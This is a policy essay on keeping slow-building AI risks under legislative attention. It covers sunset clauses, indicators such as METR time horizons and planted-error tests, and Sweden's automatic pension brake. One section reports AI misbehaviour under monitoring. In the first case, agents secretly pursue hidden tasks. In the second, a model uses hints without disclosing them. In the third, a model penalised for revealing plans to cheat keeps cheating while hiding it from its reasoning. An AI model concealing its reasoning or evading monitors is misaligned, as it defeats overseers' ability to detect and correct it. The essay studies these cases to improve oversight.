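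The next deadline, in April 2026, led to an overnight standoff and a ten-day extension. In *Keep Pushing*, Guariglia (2026) welcomed the extension as more time to win a warrant requirement. The House passed a three-year renewal later that month, but it stalled in the Senate. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension, and the law lapsed the next day. Speaker Mike Johnson had once warned that about 65% of the president's daily security briefing depended on the law.

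Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reports that the urgency had gone by mid-July. A special court had approved the programme in March for another year, so collection continued, although nobody had yet tested in court whether it could continue without the statute. Democrats were withholding their votes over Donald Trump's choice of intelligence chief, and Trump wanted an unrelated election bill in return for his signature. The deadline had made surveillance a leading topic in Congress for a few weeks, but legislators moved on once the date had passed without visible consequences.

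In November, supporters planned to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, notes that the incoming Democratic majority would probably have reformed the programme. That prospect gave those who wanted it unchanged good reason to avoid a separate debate.

The Patriot Act, passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is a better precedent. Congress made most of its temporary powers permanent in 2006, but one that stayed temporary became the legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. When that power came up for renewal in 2015, Congress let it lapse briefly, then passed a law ending bulk collection. Edward Snowden's leaks two years earlier had given legislators a reason to act, and the expiry date kept the programme's defenders from simply waiting for interest to fade.

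British renewals have more often been a formality. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in November 1974, and kept renewing or re-enacting its powers until a permanent law replaced them in 2001. The yearly debates were usually short, and the outcome was rarely in doubt. From 2001, ministers could detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. Parliament renewed that power too, and it ended only after the country's highest court ruled against it in December 2004.

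One clear exception was the police power to hold terrorism suspects for up to 28 days without charge, which lapsed unless Parliament renewed it each year. In January 2011 a new government did not ask for renewal, and the limit fell to 14 days. An expiry date can make it very easy to drop a power if the government wants to.

### Living on short extensions

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyberattacks with the government or each other. Its ten-year term ran out in September 2025. Congress has since let it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), and has otherwise extended it for short periods. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026.

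Almost everyone involved says they want the information sharing law. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that a House committee voted unanimously to renew it, officials in the Trump administration asked for a straightforward extension, and 35 business groups want ten more years. But Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee in charge, will not allow a long renewal without a provision on free speech. The dispute is about how officials deal with social media companies and has little to do with whether sharing information works.

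The damage so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share such information, told Roll Call for *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining, and that the fight had distracted people from other cybersecurity questions. He also wanted Congress to update the law for AI, which it had not done despite more than a year of recurring deadlines.

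Congress last gave the federal flood insurance programme a multi-year renewal in 2012. Since that ran out in 2017, it has passed more than 30 short extensions, usually inside bills to fund the government. The programme is heavily in debt, partly because many premiums were too low for the risk, and flood risk is growing slowly in many places. Each extension was a chance to address these problems, but Congress has mostly renewed the programme as it was. The largest reform of the period was a new way of setting premiums, which the agency that runs the programme introduced in 2021 under powers it already had.

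Short extensions are convenient because they keep a programme running without anyone having to agree about it. The issue comes back every few months, so it seems to be getting attention, but each deadline is too close for anyone to work out a reform.

### A good chance at each renewal is not enough

For a government power, an accidental lapse may be tolerable or even welcome. For a rule that protects people, repeated renewal adds up to a serious risk. Suppose companies have a legal duty to keep people checking the output of their AI systems, the duty expires every five years, and it has a 90% chance of renewal each time. The chance that it survives five renewals is

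0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

or about 59%. A duty that looks safe at every vote would have roughly a two-in-five chance of disappearing within 25 years. To have a 90% chance of lasting that long, it would need about a 98% chance each time. If legislators chose a two-year term because AI changes quickly, the same five renewals would take only ten years.

The 59% figure assumes that surviving one vote makes the next neither easier nor harder. Real laws differ in how much support they have. If nine duties in ten were certain to pass every time and the tenth was certain to fail at the first vote, the average chance at that vote would still be 90%, but 90% of the duties would survive all five. A duty that started with a 90% chance and lost support before each later vote would have less than a 59% chance of surviving all five. Legislators can also repeal a permanent law, so we shouldn't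 compare 59% with a 100% chance of survival.

A 90% chance of renewal is not too pessimistic an estimate. In 2001 Texas decided the fate of 21 agencies and continued 19 of them, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Summary of Sunset Legislation 77th Legislature* (2001). Those agencies had employees and clients to argue for keeping them, but few people would do the same for a duty to check AI output carefully.

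### What should expire

Much depends on what happens if legislators do nothing, and on who has to ask for a renewal.

| What expires | If legislators do nothing | Who has to ask for renewal |
|---|---|---|
| A safety duty | Companies are free of it | Supporters of the duty |
| An exemption from a duty | The duty applies in full | The companies that use the exemption |
| A government power | Officials lose the power | The government |
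| A technical threshold | Whatever fallback the law names | The regulator, usually |

A safety duty is the worst candidate for a sunset clause when the risk is slow-moving. By the renewal date, the public may have lost interest, but the companies that bear the duty's cost will remember the date. In Oh's model, legislators who would accept having no duty have little reason to renew it. A mandated review without expiry is safer, though easier to ignore.

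Sunset clauses work much better for exemptions. Suppose a regulator lets a company replace human review with AI review for three years. To continue after that, the company has to ask, and the regulator can demand evidence that the AI catches at least as many errors. The company needs the decision, and it also has the information and money to make a case. If everybody forgets, human review resumes. That would be expensive for a company that had let its reviewers go, so the law should require companies to keep some of them.

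Sunset clauses have traditionally applied to government powers, and the case for them is good where officials could abuse a power, such as the power to seize computers or inspect private messages. The case is weaker for routine monitoring, because if a regulator's right to ask companies how they check their AI systems expired, the government would no longer be able to follow the trend it was tracking.

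Technical thresholds go out of date faster than the duties attached to them. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act both use the computing power spent on training to decide which models face extra duties. A legislature could let the threshold expire while keeping the duty, but it has to specify what applies if nobody agrees on a new one, because otherwise the duty might apply to nobody. A strict fallback would give companies a reason to help find a better threshold.

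### Expiry dates in AI legislation

American lawmakers have mostly discussed expiry dates as a limit on federal attempts to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years. Two senators negotiated a five-year version, but the deal collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

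The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan draft released in June 2026, shortened the proposed preemption of state laws to three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would override state laws on developing AI models but not those on using them. It would override California's rule that developers publish summaries of their training data, and replace the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal duties, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill turns a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling.

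An override of this kind works like an exemption, so supporters of state laws are much better off if it expires. If Congress did nothing after three years, state laws would normally become enforceable again, and the companies that preferred a single national rule would have to win another vote. But three years is a long time in AI, and states might pass few new laws and let their enforcement staff go in the meantime. Congress could also extend the override a few months at a time, as it does with flood insurance.

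The same draft would authorise $100 million a year for a federal AI standards centre from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Funding may continue after an end date like this, because Congress routinely funds programmes whose authorisation has expired. It gave them about $500 billion in 2024.

A later Senate draft would also override state AI laws while giving the government power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the bipartisan Senate talks had stalled by the end of September.

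Utah's 2024 AI law, which requires companies in some situations to tell people that they are dealing with AI, was due to expire in May 2025. Legislators gave it a real second look, extending it to July 2027 and, in the same session, narrowing the situations that require disclosure. California's SB 53 has no expiry date and relies instead on the yearly advice to legislators about its definitions.

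The EU AI Act does not expire either, but some of the European Commission's powers under it do. The Commission can update parts of the Act by itself, including the computing threshold for the most capable models. This power lasts for five years from August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission has to report on it nine months before each term ends. The power therefore cannot lapse through neglect, but nobody has to take a second look before it renews.

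### The case for letting AI rules expire

People who fear premature regulation would apply sunsets much more widely. The Institute for Policy Innovation's *It's Time We Gave Every Law a Time Limit* proposes limits of five years for every new law or regulation and ten for every new agency, so that each has to be justified again. In 2012 the policy analyst Adam Thierer suggested that technology rules should expire within about two years. Supporters argue that legislators understand new technologies poorly and rarely repeal their mistakes. Meanwhile, large companies adapt to a bad rule and may come to favor it because it burdens smaller competitors more.

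There are good reasons to put sunset clauses in AI laws. A 2023 law that described AI mainly as a chatbot would have fitted the agents of 2026 badly. Gersen's point about new risks also applies, since legislators could well choose the wrong duties at first. *After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can keep affecting behaviour after it expires, even behaviour that never depended on enforcement, so a company that had built good review habits might keep them.

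I would not rely on that for human oversight, which costs money every day and slows a company down while its competitors speed up. The argument for universal sunsets also depends on legislators weighing the evidence fairly at each renewal. Companies can show exactly what a safety duty costs them, while politicians would get little credit for keeping it if Healy and Malhotra are right. Uncertainty also does harm, because companies that expect a duty to end in two years have less reason to train people to carry it out. New organisations may have held back from sharing information under the cyber law for a similar reason.

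Legislators can address the worry about outdated rules by letting the technical details expire while the duty itself stays in force. Sometimes, though, the choice is between a temporary duty and none at all. Suppose a permanent duty has a 30% chance of passing and a temporary one has a 60% chance. If each renewal has a 90% chance of succeeding, the temporary duty has about a 35% chance of passing and still being in force after five renewals, slightly better than the permanent duty's 30%. It is also twice as likely to protect anyone in the first five years. Supporters of a safety rule may reasonably accept an expiry date in that case. They would do well to ask for a staffed review a year or two before that date, and for a fallback if the duty lapses that the companies would also like to avoid.

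## Which indicators can show a slow AI risk building up?

Legislators renewing an expiring law or reading a mandated review need to know whether the problem has grown since they last considered it. A long-horizon indicator is meant to show this. Most official statistics never get a minister's attention, and those that do tend to share four features: they are comparable across editions, they are published on a date fixed in advance, the body that compiles them is independent of the people it judges, and there is some value at which a decision is needed. The projected date on which Social Security's reserves run out is an unusually clear example of such a value.

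An indicator can sometimes draw attention without a triggering event. In December 2001, results from PISA, an international test of fifteen-year-olds, showed German pupils below the average for industrialised countries. German newspapers covered the results for months, and within a few years the state education ministers had agreed on common standards. American pupils had done no better than average, but few people in Washington noticed. In *When Do Numbers Count?*, Kerstin Martens and Dennis Niemann (2013) attribute the difference partly to expectations, because Germans had believed their schools were good. A low figure for human oversight of AI might have a similar effect where companies have assured everyone that a person checks the output.

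### Outcomes and the conditions before them

Britain's Climate Change Committee ultimately wants emissions to fall, but they also fall in a warm winter or a recession. In 2022 it therefore published a monitoring framework that works backwards from emissions in each part of the economy. For home heating, the committee tracks how many households have replaced a gas boiler with a heat pump. It also tracks what has to be in place before they will, such as trained installers and electricity that is cheap enough compared with gas, and the policies meant to bring this about.

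The conditions usually change first. If too few people are training as installers this year, heat pump sales will fall short in a few years and emissions will later be higher than planned, so the committee can warn ministers while there is time to act. But the early measures are only as reliable as the theory connecting them to the outcome.

For human oversight of AI, the outcome is harm from mistakes that somebody should have caught. Nobody collects figures on this harm, and waiting for them would mean noticing the risk only after the harm was done. Whether reviewers catch mistakes is an earlier indicator, and the conditions that let them do so are earlier still. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides these conditions into human, technical and organisational factors, such as whether overseers have the right skills, whether they can see how the system works, and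 whether they have enough time. Time per review is easy to record and would probably change early, but it is ambiguous because a good tool can make a reviewer faster without making the review worse.

### Task length as a measure of capability

The best-known indicator of capability accumulation comes from METR, a nonprofit in California that tests AI models. Its "time horizon" expresses what a model can do in terms of human working time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the calculation has four steps:

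1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task.
2. An AI agent attempts each task, normally six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

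The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how quickly success drops off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b were 1, a task four times as long as the horizon would have a 20% chance.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model works alone for two hours, or that it can do anything a person can do in two hours. METR says the human times are like those of a new hire or a freelancer, who would take longer than someone who already knew the project.

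In METR's first chart, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Later measurements put the doubling time at about four months. METR updated the chart on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a doubling time of 3.6 months and a horizon of about one working week for recent models. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate.

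METR's time horizon trend is about as clear a sign as indicators give that something is building up, and it has held up well to outside checks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. Counting the attempts at which people failed raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A government can therefore rely on the chart for the direction and rough speed of the trend, but much less for whether a model has passed a specific horizon, such as 40 hours.

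Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that nearly all tasks lasting two to thirty minutes were about equally hard for AI. Moving from three-minute to thirty-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from thirty-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

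The tests also become less informative as models improve. By early 2026 METR's set contained 19 software tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Once a model passes most of the hardest tasks, its score is a poor measure of how much more it could do, and in May METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but someone then has to find out how long they take people. When METR (2026) expanded the set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

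Switching to longer tasks also breaks the continuity of the series. METR could not directly compare growth over the whole period between the old task set and the January one because it had not re-estimated some of the older data. Statistical offices have the same problem with consumer price indices when people change what they buy. They track the old and new baskets of goods side by side for a while, then join the two series at the overlap. METR could do the same if it replaced tasks before models mastered them. The full title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

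The measure's results also depend on which tasks it covers. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths on real work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates derived from METR's measure. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 and 41 times longer. The November update included some work that calls for judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

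A gap of that size matters a great deal for forecasting when AI will replace researchers, but less for noticing accumulation, as long as both kinds of task length are growing. However, Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, which suggests publishing the messy measure next to the clean one. Neither measure has a known value at which institutions should make a decision, because nobody has established what becomes dangerous at a horizon of a month that was safe at a week.

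### Measuring acceleration inside one company

METR has also tried to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

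Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index of many benchmark results has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's staff would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

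The estimate depends on its baseline as much as on current progress. If 2024 and most of 2025 were unusually slow for Anthropic, a return to normal would look like acceleration. METR lists this as one way it could be wrong. Many benchmarks in the index are also close to saturation.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the released models alone could be read as one jump in an otherwise steady trend, and that the acceleration becomes clear only with the unreleased ones. An outsider working from public models might therefore have missed it, because only the developer had the most useful data.

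In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could remove anything non-public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would add to the risk that the indicator is supposed to track, but it leaves the public with the conclusions and little of the evidence. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, according to Bot Mutiny.

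According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR takes no payment for this work and is funded by donations. That makes it financially independent, but it can return to a company only if invited. METR notes that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

This indicator is unusual in having a value that calls for a decision. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was speeding up its work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure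 was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

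This is a problem even if everyone acted in good faith. The threshold is 2 and the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, so whether the threshold was met depends on how the uncertainty is resolved, and in August the developer was deciding that for itself. Evidence that is easier to collect would not have settled the question. Anthropic's February report relied partly on a survey of its own staff, but in May METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, for reasons including its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

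### Do people still catch the mistakes?

No measure of eroding oversight is as established as the time horizon. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective when it makes harms less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this, each of which suggests something to measure. People can take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or rely on it so selectively that people and AI together do better than either alone.

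How often people override the system is the easiest number to collect, but it is close to useless on its own. A falling rate may mean that the AI is better or that people are less careful, as with the rising approvals that Yu and colleagues measured. A high rate is no more reassuring. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors dismissed between 49% and 96% of computerised drug warnings, often for the good reason that the warnings were irrelevant.

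How often people override an AI is more informative when somebody knows whether the AI was right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists judged about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were about 80% and 20%. The experiment included more bad suggestions than a decent system would make, so the exact rates may not hold in a clinic. But the gap between the two rates directly measures how far people defer to a machine, and a hospital or a software company could track it over time.

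Airports have routinely planted errors to test their baggage screeners for more than twenty years. Software inserts the image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray picture of an ordinary bag, records whether the screener notices it, and then reveals that it was a test. Anyone testing code reviewers this way would also have to remove the planted faults automatically before people used the program.

### A worked example

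Suppose a company runs such a test every quarter (all its numbers here are invented). In the first quarter, its reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors. A year later, their true catch rate has fallen to 70%. How many planted errors must each test contain for the company to notice the drop?

By the usual convention, a test should give a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and should pick up a real fall 80% of the time. The number of planted errors in each quarter is then roughly

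n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The first bracket contains the standard values for those two error rates. The second reflects how much luck affects a single quarter's result, and the last is the size of the fall. Because the fall is squared, small changes are very expensive to detect:

| True catch rate in the two tests | Planted errors needed in each |
|---|---|
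| 80% and 60% | about 80 |
| 80% and 70% | about 290 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,090 |
| 80% and 77.5% | about 4,200 |

With only 50 planted errors a quarter, the company would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting the fall to 70%.

The bottom row matters most for a slow-moving risk. If the catch rate slips by 2.5 percentage points a quarter, it takes a year to fall from 80% to 70%. A manager who compares each quarter with the one before would need about 4,200 planted errors each quarter to detect the decline. Comparing with the first quarter needs 290, and fitting a trend through all five results needs about 235. The baseline should therefore be fixed and included in every edition. Without a fixed baseline, the result is what fisheries scientists call "shifting baselines", in which each generation takes the stocks it first saw as normal and a long decline looks like a series of small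 fluctuations.

Real tests would need to be larger, because results from the same person tend to be similar. If each reviewer received ten planted errors and the results within each reviewer had a slight correlation of 0.05, the required sample would rise from 290 to about 420.

The planted errors also have to be rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had people look for objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A company that plants errors in every other change will therefore overestimate how well its reviewers catch rare errors. At one planted error per hundred changes, a test with 290 planted errors requires 29,000 reviews a quarter. Large software companies can manage that, but smaller ones would have to pool their results.

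Keeping the difficulty constant is harder than getting the numbers. Reviewers will learn what a planted error looks like, especially if their manager's bonus depends on the score. An AI reviewer may catch the error before any person sees it, so the test has to record separately what people and the AI each caught. An outside body could write the errors, keep part of the set secret and unchanged so that results can be compared across years, and replace the rest each year. Reviewers should also know that tests take place, though not when. In 2021 the maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, banned the University of Minnesota from contributing after its researchers had submitted deliberately flawed changes without asking.

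### Taking the AI away

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025) has become the standard evidence that people may lose skills through working with AI. The study covered four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system that highlights possible polyps on the screen. It included only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the system, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

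If deskilling was the cause, it happened remarkably quickly, and to doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Critics pointed out that the study was observational and that different patients came in the two periods. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. Even when doctors used the AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is below the earlier rate without it. Either the AI helped little or something other than lost skill, such as workload or a different mix of patients, lowered detection.

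The result justifies testing for deskilling, but it does not reliably show how much occurs. A stronger study would include a comparison group of doctors who work without AI throughout, and would follow both groups for longer than three months.

The researchers could look for a decline because hospitals had recorded adenoma detection for years and earlier work had linked it to cancer risk. In a large American study from 2014, each additional percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of later colorectal cancer among that doctor's patients. Few other professions that are adopting AI have a comparable measure from before its arrival. An institution that wants to measure unaided skill should begin while some people still work without AI, and should schedule sessions without it afterwards, much as pilots practise flying without the autopilot.

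### Whether monitors can read a model's reasoning

AI systems now do some of the checking of other AI systems, and this works partly because many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. If that text became unreadable, or stopped reflecting what the model was doing, monitors would lose one of their best sources of information, and no accident would alert people to the loss.

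METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test that could become an indicator. An agent works on an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another, and a second model reviews its actions and tries to detect the secret task. METR measured how detection varied with the strength of the two models, and how much seeing the agent's reasoning helped the monitor. Repeating the test on the same tasks with each new agent model would show whether reading the reasoning still helped. The monitor would also have to stay the same, because a better monitor could hide a decline in how much the reasoning reveals.

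A model's reasoning can be readable without showing how the model reached its answer. When Anthropic's researchers put hints about the answer into test questions in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the hints but mentioned them in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Training a model to score well on this measure can also easily make the measure unreliable. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model during training whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it. A regulator that set a maximum number of suspicious thoughts could get the same result. It would do better to require developers to disclose whether they train on the reasoning at all, and to have someone else hold the test set.

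### Labour's share of national income

The argument about gradual disempowerment depends on people losing economic importance, and one existing indicator of this is labour's share of national income. This is the part that goes to workers as pay and benefits, while the rest goes mainly to owners of capital. Statistical agencies have published it for decades, on fixed dates and without the involvement of AI companies, and in those respects it is better than any indicator designed for AI.

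The weakness of labour's share of income as an indicator is that too many things affect it. In the American business sector, it fell from about 63% in 2000 to about 57% in the mid-2010s, before modern AI could have had much effect. Economists still disagree about why. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin (2013) attributed about a third of the decline to how statisticians treat the self-employed, and stressed the offshoring of labour-intensive work. David Autor and colleagues (2020) emphasised the growth of very large firms that need few workers for each dollar of sales. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng (2020) attributed the decline to an accounting change that counts software and research as investment.

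AI makes these problems worse. A data-centre boom raises both chip makers' profits and electricians' wages well before any office worker loses a job. Profits from AI may appear in one country and the lost wages in another. The share also swings with the business cycle, so a few bad quarters prove little. Comparing industries or occupations that use AI heavily with similar ones that do not would give better evidence of AI's effect, though workers move between them and companies choose where to adopt AI for reasons that also affect pay.

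For the disempowerment argument, a more direct indicator would be the share of government revenue that depends on people's work. Income and payroll taxes provide around four fifths of American federal revenue, although part of the income tax falls on investments. A finance ministry could separate out the part that comes from wages and publish it every year at almost no cost. It would still have to decide how low was too low, and oil states vary too much in how accountable they are to provide a precise threshold.

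### Watching from outside, and who should own the figures

If developers control the best data, outsiders can look for evidence elsewhere. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring AI through open sources, as investigators already do with weapons programmes and human rights abuses. Drawing on a review of research and 14 interviews with practitioners, it identifies 12 traces that a loss of control might leave. Some are technical, such as unexpected network connections. A patient researcher could find others online, in conversations with AI systems that users post, incident databases, and procurement records or budgets that show an institution handing more to AI than it had announced.

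In the nearer-term scenario, an organisation legitimately deploys an AI agent that drifts beyond what its operators intended. The scenario includes the erosion of oversight, so monitoring has to cover how people respond to the agent as well as what the agent does. The best existing data on this erosion are publicly available code reviews from software projects.

Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that open sources can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Companies hold many of the most informative records, and systems that run on an organisation's own machines leave little evidence that outsiders can see. The researchers also had no confirmed case on which to test their methods. Counts of posted conversations go up when more people use AI or when the subject is in the news, so without an estimate of total use to divide by, they would partly measure public attention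 to the subject.

Steady funding from outside the industry has been identified as the most valuable single step. It would give the indicators an independent owner and a regular publication date, but it would not secure the data. National statistical offices solved a similar problem long ago. Companies must give them commercially sensitive figures, but the offices are legally bound to keep each company's return secret, and the public sees only the totals. An office with such powers could collect results from hundreds of firms on the share of deliberately planted errors that their checks catch, then publish an average without embarrassing any particular firm. The method works less well for frontier research, where there are so few developers that any total would reveal something about each of them. The office might have to publish a single index number for that research and let a few cleared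 reviewers, chosen by someone other than the companies, see how it was calculated.

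## Can a rule act when nobody is paying attention?

Even a good indicator leaves the decision to people who may be busy with something else when the figure comes out. With an automatic trigger, politicians agree on a rule once, while they are interested, and officials later apply it without asking them again. Like a sunset clause, a trigger changes what happens if nobody acts, but it depends on the size of the problem rather than the date.

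### Sweden's pension brake

In Sweden's public pension system, today's workers' contributions pay for today's pensions. Each worker has an account that records what they have paid in and normally grows in line with average income. The pension depends on the size of the account at retirement and the life expectancy of people that age. The contribution rate is fixed, so a shrinking workforce or a long recession could leave the system owing more than it can pay.

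Parliament therefore adopted an automatic balance mechanism in May 2001, as *The new Swedish pension system* records. Swedes call it the brake. Settergren (2021), in *Comments on automatic balancing mechanism in Swedish earnings-related pension system*, describes it as the "final" stabiliser, behind three other features that also help to keep the system solvent. It depends on one number:

balance ratio = (contribution asset + buffer fund) / pension liability

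The contribution asset is an estimate of the value of future contributions. The Swedish Pensions Agency's *Mathematical Description of the Balance Ratio* calculates it by multiplying a year's contributions by the turnover duration, the average time between the system receiving money and paying it out, which is a little over 30 years. The buffer fund holds past surpluses. The liability is everything the system owes to workers and pensioners. The agency calculates the ratio every year and the government confirms it.

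Suppose contributions are 100 billion kronor a year and the turnover duration is 32 years (these figures are invented). The contribution asset is then 3,200 billion. With 340 billion in the buffer fund and a liability of 3,650 billion, the ratio is 3,540 / 3,650, or about 0.97. A ratio below 1 means that the system owes more than it has, and the brake comes on. If average income grew by 3%, the accounts would normally grow by 3% too. Instead, the agency multiplies the two figures:

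1.03 × 0.97 ≈ 0.999

Workers' accounts therefore shrink by about 0.1%. Pensions in this example fall by about 1.7% (0.999 / 1.016), because their indexation also deducts 1.6% a year. This deduction offsets the higher starting level of Swedish pensions, which in effect pays out 1.6% of annual growth in advance. Without the brake, pensions would have risen by 1.4%.

Once the ratio is above 1 again, the rule makes indexation run faster than income growth until pensions have returned to their normal path. The Swedish Pensions Agency reported a ratio of 1.0198 for 2013, which added 1.98% to that year's indexation. Settergren, who developed the mechanism, explains that the calculation uses only past transactions. This gives politicians much less to dispute than in the United States, where Social Security actuaries have to assume birth rates decades ahead.

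### What happened in 2010

The buffer funds lost more than a fifth of their value in the stock market crash of 2008, and the ratio fell below 1 for the first time. Because the formula has a two-year lag, the cut was due in 2010, an election year.

In 2009 the parties responsible for the pension system softened the rule by changing the law to use a three-year average of the buffer fund's value instead of its year-end value. This raised the ratio from about 0.967 to about 0.983, and pensions fell by 3.0% in 2010 instead of roughly 4.5%. The government also cut pensioners' taxes. Many pensioners still noticed the reduction, and the Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange Report and Sweden’s Pensions in 2008* (2010) says that "people are talking more about pensions than ever".

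Averaging postponed part of the adjustment, and pensions fell by another 4.3% in 2011. In the mid-2010s the parties softened the brake again, so only a third of any shortfall now affects indexation each year. In the worked example, the ratio would count as 0.99 instead of 0.97, and pensions would rise by about 0.4%.

Politicians twice weakened the brake but did not switch it off. Pensions fell in an election year without any minister having to propose the cut, which few would have done. This is unusually clear evidence that a rule's design changed what happened. The brake also put pensions on the agenda, but only when the cut was about to happen, so people were watching for part of the episode. An automatic rule can be forgotten for years, but people notice it when the losses come, and it has to survive that attention.

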